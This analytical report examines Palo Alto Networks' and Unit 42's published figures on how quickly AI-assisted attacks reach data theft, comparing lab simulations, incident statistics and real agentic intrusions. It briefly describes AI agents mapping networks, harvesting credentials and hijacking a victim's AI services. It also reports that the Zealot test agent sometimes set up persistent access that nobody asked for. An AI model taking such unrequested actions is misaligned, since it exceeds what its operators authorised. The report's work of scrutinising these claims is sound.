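THEPHILBIZNEWS's *AI supercharges cyber threats to 15 minutes*, which covers a company roundtable in the Philippines, reports that the time needed to develop and launch ransomware had fallen from nine days to 15 minutes. Both numbers appear on the company's September 2024 slide, but the nine days was a past time for data theft, and the 15 minutes was a projected time for building ransomware. Either the presenters or the reporter seems to have combined the first figure for data theft with the last figure for ransomware.

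Unit 42's later figures have also changed as others repeated them. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that attackers were moving four times faster "on average" than a year before, but the fourfold change applies to the fastest 25% of thefts.

Searches found no use of the speed claims by a government, a parliament or an international body such as the World Economic Forum, apart from Whitmore's two testimonies. The news coverage they found was mostly in the trade press. They also found no published criticism of the claims, though this is only weak evidence that nobody has made any. Palo Alto Networks does not seem to have issued a correction. The September 2025 post was unchanged in April 2026, and the white paper page still had its opening line in October.

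### The company's interest

Palo Alto Networks sells products that customers would want if attacks took 25 minutes. Both of De Angelo's posts end by recommending Cortex XDR, which detects attacks and can isolate infected machines automatically. In December, Whitmore called for financial regulators to recognise AI-driven security operations platforms as "a best practice". The company's own platform of this kind, XSIAM, had 740 customers by June 2026 and was bringing in more than $600 million a year, twice as much as a year earlier. On the June call, Arora told investors that Mythos "has increased the terminal value of the entire cybersecurity industry".

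Nearly all the changes to the figures helped this sales argument by making real attacks look faster or AI look more responsible for their speed. But staff seem more likely to have kept reusing a memorable number without checking its source than to have set out to deceive. The company published an accurate account in August 2025, between two misleading blog posts, and the 100-fold figure understates the drop from nine days to 25 minutes. Still, a company testifying to Congress should check its figures, especially when asking for rules that favour its own products.

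The company's best defence is that somebody has to give these warnings, and few organisations are better placed to do so. Unit 42 investigates hundreds of breaches a year, and victims seldom publish the details. Its general warning has also held up fairly well. CyberScoop reported on a live Unit 42 investigation in which an attacker used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in under 10 hours. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker who used frontier AI to get through a company's defences.

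This is a good reason to take seriously what Unit 42's investigators find in real cases, but not to treat a time measured in a laboratory as the time a real attack takes. Unit 42's staff can also be more careful than the company's marketing. Sherrod DeGrippo, its vice president of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that fully agentic attacks were not far off, but that "right now it's piece by piece by piece".

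The company could also have made most of its case with the real figures. If one in five thefts is over within an hour, a security team that needs a day to respond will be too late to stop those thefts, which is a decent argument for automating part of the response.

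## 2026: what later incidents and tests show

In February 2026, Unit 42 reported that the fastest quarter of data thefts had become four times faster in a year, while the median had not changed. Better evidence that attackers were using AI agents in real break-ins came that summer and autumn. The best-documented of those attacks took just under 10 hours, but Unit 42 has not published how long the attack took to reach the data theft.

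### The 72-minute figure

Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 cases, with victims based in over 50 countries.

| Time to exfiltration | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Share within an hour | 19% | 22% |
| Median | about 2 days | 2 days |

The fastest attacks got faster, but about half of thefts still took two days or longer, as in 2023 and 2024.

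The fourfold change also depends on fewer cases than it seems. In 2024, only about six in every 100 thefts took between one hour and 285 minutes, so a small increase in quick thefts could lower the cutoff a lot. At most six more thefts in every 100 finished within 72 minutes in 2025 than in 2024.

Chance alone could explain the rise from 19% to 22%, even if every case in both reports had involved a theft that Unit 42 could time, and many did not. Chance could also explain the more impressive-looking drop to 72 minutes if Unit 42 timed only 100 to 200 thefts a year.

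Unit 42 labels the new figures "calendar year 2025", but it drew its cases from October 2024 to September 2025. The previous report ran to December 2024, so both reports cover the last three months of 2024. If Unit 42 counted those cases in both years, the real change between the years may have been larger than the reported one. If it sorted the cases by calendar year instead, its 2025 figures cover only nine months.

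Unit 42 also worked nearly twice as many cases a month as in the previous edition, and the share of victims based in the United States fell from about 80% to 65%. Online business software was involved in 23% of cases, up from 18% in 2024. In one, attackers used valid access tokens from a sales tool to reach a company's customer records in Salesforce. An attacker with a working token can start copying data almost at once, much as in the MOVEit thefts, and doesn't need AI. Unit 42 doesn't give separate times for these cases, so it's unclear how much they affected the overall times.

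Palo Alto Networks' announcements left out most of this. Its press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), credits attackers' use of AI with "accelerating attack speeds by 4x". A blog post from the same day, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), has "Attacks Now 4x Faster" in its headline. Both describe 72 minutes as the time the fastest attacks took, but it is the slowest time within the fastest quarter of attacks.

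In the press, Milburn (2026) reported a change in exfiltration speeds "from five hours to approximately 72 minutes" without mentioning that it applied only to the fastest quarter of cases. The headline of Salivio (2026), *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes*, also omits this, though the article itself refers to the fastest intrusions. AlgeriaTech's *The 72-Minute Number, In Context* explains that the median is longer, but calls the 72 minutes "breakout time". That term, which the security company CrowdStrike uses in its reports, normally means the time an attacker takes to get from the first machine to another, which usually happens well before any data leaves.

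### How much of the change was due to AI

Unit 42 presented the 72-minute figure as confirmation of its 25-minute laboratory simulation. Right after mentioning the simulation, it wrote that "Real-world IR data reflects this acceleration". But the 72-minute figure comes from all the thefts that Unit 42 timed, whether or not the attackers used AI, and the company again published no comparison of thefts with and without AI.

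Unit 42 may not be able to tell how often attackers used AI. It admitted that much of their AI use happens on their own infrastructure, "beyond our ability to directly observe". If a criminal asks a chatbot to explain an error message and then types the corrected command, the victim's logs contain only the command. AI may therefore have helped in many more cases than investigators noticed, but for the same reason Unit 42 can't know that AI caused attacks to get faster.

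The report is also inconsistent about how common attackers' use of AI had become. Unit 42 wrote in the chapter on AI that attackers had moved to "routine operational use" in 2025, but Rubin wrote in the introduction that they were "still early in their adoption".

Unit 42 did offer some direct evidence of AI use. In one ransomware case, it recovered scripts for spreading through the network, disabling security tools and launching the ransomware on hundreds of machines. The scripts had unusually thorough comments and came in several versions built from a template, which Unit 42 considered consistent with AI help. In another case, its negotiators noticed that an extortionist's replies were oddly uniform in tone, grammar and timing. Neither clue is conclusive, since careful programmers also write comments and criminals can reuse old messages.

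The evidence is stronger in a case where an employee attacked their own company's systems. Forensic analysis found that the employee had used the company's AI assistant to research the systems, write a program to knock them offline, and fix errors. Unit 42 thought the employee probably couldn't have attacked as effectively without the assistant. The least menacing example is an extortionist who was visibly drunk and in bed when he recorded a threat video, reading an AI-written script off a screen.

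Most of these examples have little bearing on time to exfiltration. Negotiations and threat videos come after the theft, so they can't shorten that time. The employee already had access to the systems and was trying to disrupt them. Only the ransomware scripts might have saved time before a theft, and Unit 42 doesn't say how much.

### The September 2026 attack

On 2 September 2026, Unit 42 published an account of an attacker who used AI agents to break into a company and then demanded money. It is the best evidence so far that AI can carry out most of a serious real attack.

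The attacker got in through an exposed web service, and an agent mapped the company's internal systems. Other agents searched the company's source code for passwords and access tokens, which led to administrator credentials and then to keys for its cloud accounts. The attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but a rule protecting those files from unapproved changes blocked the attempt. The attacker then took over the company's own AI services and used them for further work. The operation took less than 10 hours.

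Unit 42 first called this a ransomware attack, but it corrected the post the next day and now describes "a ransom attack". *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the post, found no mention of encryption in it. The correction makes little difference to a comparison with the 25-minute simulation, because the simulation's timing also ended at data theft.

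According to Unit 42, a human attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions throughout, while the agents carried out the steps, shared their results and adjusted their plans. Cornelißen's description of the post's diagram adds that the human took over tasks on which the agents got stuck. The attacker also had the documentation agent write an 80-page audit of the victim's security failings.

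Unit 42 learned of the attacker's use of AI partly from the attacker, who said during negotiations that they had used frontier models and purpose-built agent frameworks. Extortionists have an obvious reason to sound formidable. Cornelißen argues that the attribution to AI rests on this statement alone, not on forensic work.

That seems too sceptical. Unit 42's investigators also observed calls to several AI agents running in parallel, structured text files that passed information between agents and sessions, and scripts they judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. Since the attacker used the victim's AI services for part of the operation, some of those calls may well have been in the victim's own logs. But Cornelißen is right that Unit 42 names no model or framework, so outsiders can't tell how capable the AI was.

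The estimate of the time saved is much weaker. Unit 42 wrote that the damage was comparable to what several red teams could do together, and that people would normally have needed around two weeks. It did not explain how it reached this number. A week earlier, Rubin had told reporters that what is almost certainly the same attack would have taken "at least 10 days" without AI, according to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*.

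The two estimates may be the same one, since two weeks contain 10 working days. If so, the speed-up depends on which hours are counted. Two weeks around the clock is 336 hours, about 34 times as long as the attack, while ten eight-hour working days is 80 hours, or eight times as long. An agent can save an attacker time by working through the night, but that is different from doing each task faster.

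People have also carried out large attacks in under 10 hours. RansomHub's theft from a municipal government took no more than seven hours, and Unit 42 didn't mention AI in that case. The September attack was unusual because of how much the attacker did in under 10 hours. Unit 42 counted more than 50 techniques from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and found that the attacker had set up five ways of keeping access. A human gang that only wanted files to sell would not have done most of this.

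The attack's ten hours and the laboratory's 25 minutes measure different things. Unit 42 gave no times for the individual stages of the attack, so the attacker may have stolen the first useful data within an hour or near the end. The attack therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the laboratory result.

### Other attacks with AI agents

In late November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described further Unit 42 research into campaigns where attackers used autonomous agents, as in the September attack. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 10 such campaigns between July and September, against targets that included government, logistics and education. In each one, the attackers gained a foothold through a vulnerable web application and then handed over to an agent.

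In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or roughly one every ten seconds. But those 140 minutes were spread over two days. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

Time to exfiltration can understate AI's effect on attacks. If an agent works for 140 minutes but its operator leaves it idle for most of two days before taking any data, the theft counts as a two-day case, the same as the current median. AI could greatly reduce the work in an attack while barely changing the figure Unit 42 publishes. The operator could then use the time saved to attack more victims, which wouldn't necessarily change the median either.

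Other companies have seen similar attacks. In May, Alger (2026) reported in Security Magazine on an intrusion that researchers at the security company Sysdig believed AI had driven entirely. The attack began with a vulnerable data-analysis tool, moved through the victim's cloud account and ended with the theft of a database. CyberScoop later reported on a late-June ransomware attack that Sysdig considered the first of its kind, with an AI agent managing the extortion operation from reconnaissance to ransom note, though the agent did not carry out every step. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described recent intrusions in which attackers had used agent frameworks to automate much of the work.

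These companies also sell security services, so they share some of Palo Alto Networks' incentives. But they investigate attacks separately, so they are unlikely to have all mistaken ordinary scripts for AI agents.

Unit 42's staff have differed over how much AI-assisted attacks should change defences. Some time after the February report, Andy Piazza, its senior director of threat intelligence, told a Unit 42 interviewer that such attacks had not yet reached a level that called for organisations to redesign their defensive strategy. In August, Rubin called the change "a generational shift in cybersecurity". According to CyberScoop, Unit 42 had estimated in April that attackers would have capabilities like those of Mythos within a year, and Rubin thought the early waves had already arrived. The two men may have differed only because they spoke at different times in a fast-moving year.

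### Zealot

After Anthropic reported that AI had autonomously carried out 80–90% of a state-sponsored spying campaign, Unit 42 built a cloud attack system called Zealot to find out whether AI could complete an attack without a person guiding each decision. Unit 42 published Zealot in April 2026.

The researchers tested Zealot in an isolated Google Cloud environment that they had deliberately made vulnerable. They placed it on a machine there and gave it one short instruction, to steal sensitive data from a database. A supervising agent decided each step and gave tasks to three specialist agents. Zealot reached the data, and in some runs it also took actions nobody had asked for, such as setting up a way to keep its access.

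Zealot was not fully autonomous. Researchers sometimes had to step in because its agents got stuck in loops or spent a long time on an irrelevant machine. Unit 42 disclosed this but again did not name the models.

Zealot took two to three minutes to go from initial access to data theft, according to a summary on daily.dev, *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. That would make it about 8 to 12 times faster than the 25-minute simulation. It is unclear whether the researchers intervened in the timed run. The comparison also can't show that AI had improved by that much, because Zealot started inside a small environment with flaws its makers had planted. A person who knew the environment, or an ordinary script written for it, might have been just as fast.

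### The claim of 39 seconds

In May 2026 the company published an even lower figure, 39 seconds from initial access to data exfiltration. De Angelo (2026), in *39 Seconds*, attributed the figure to Unit 42 research and wrote that it "isn't hypothetical".

De Angelo doesn't name the research behind the 39-second figure. The post links to a podcast interview with Whitmore and recommends the 2026 incident response report, but the figure does not appear in that report. Zealot doesn't seem to be the source either, since its reported time was at least two minutes. The figure is not usable as evidence until the company identifies the case or test behind it.

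De Angelo presented 39 seconds as how long it takes to lose your data, but in Unit 42's own figures, about three-quarters of thefts took more than 72 minutes. A theft in 39 seconds is quite possible, even without AI, because a script with a working password for an online storage account could start copying files in less time than that.

The same post describes a "400-times" yearly increase in exfiltration speed, but the figure in the report is four times. Most likely, someone converted "4x" to 400% and then dropped the percent sign. Someone may instead have compared the 285 minutes from 2024 with the 39 seconds, which would give a factor of about 438. That would compare the cutoff for the fastest quarter of attacks in one year with what may be a single attack in the next.

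### Comparing the clocks

The published times start and stop at different points, and half of those below contain no information about AI.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, fastest quarter, 2025 | Initial compromise | Confirmed data theft | 72 minutes | Speed only |
| Unit 42, median, 2025 | Initial compromise | Confirmed data theft | 2 days | Speed only |
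| Sophos, median, 2024 | Start of the attack | Exfiltration | 73 hours | Speed only |
| Mandiant, median dwell time, 2023 | Attacker's arrival | Detection | 10 days | Mainly speed of detection |
| 25-minute simulation | Initial compromise, according to Palo Alto Networks | Exfiltration | 25 minutes | What attackers with AI can do in a laboratory |
| Zealot | Initial access | Exfiltration | 2–3 minutes | What AI agents can do in a prepared cloud environment |
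| September 2026 attack | Not specified | Not specified | Under 10 hours | What one attacker with AI agents did to a real company |
| Agent campaign described by Faisal | Agent's first activity | Agent's last activity | 140 active minutes over 2 days | How quickly an agent works in a real network |

Neither Sophos nor Mandiant separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so their figures are consistent both with AI greatly speeding up a few attacks and with AI having no effect.

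The simulation, Zealot and the attacks with agents involve AI, but none of the times in the table can be compared with a measured human time for the same task. The September attack comes closest, because Unit 42 estimated how long people would have taken. That estimate deserves some weight because Unit 42's investigators have worked on hundreds of breaches. AI probably saved that attacker days, but the estimate is still an expert guess about a single case.
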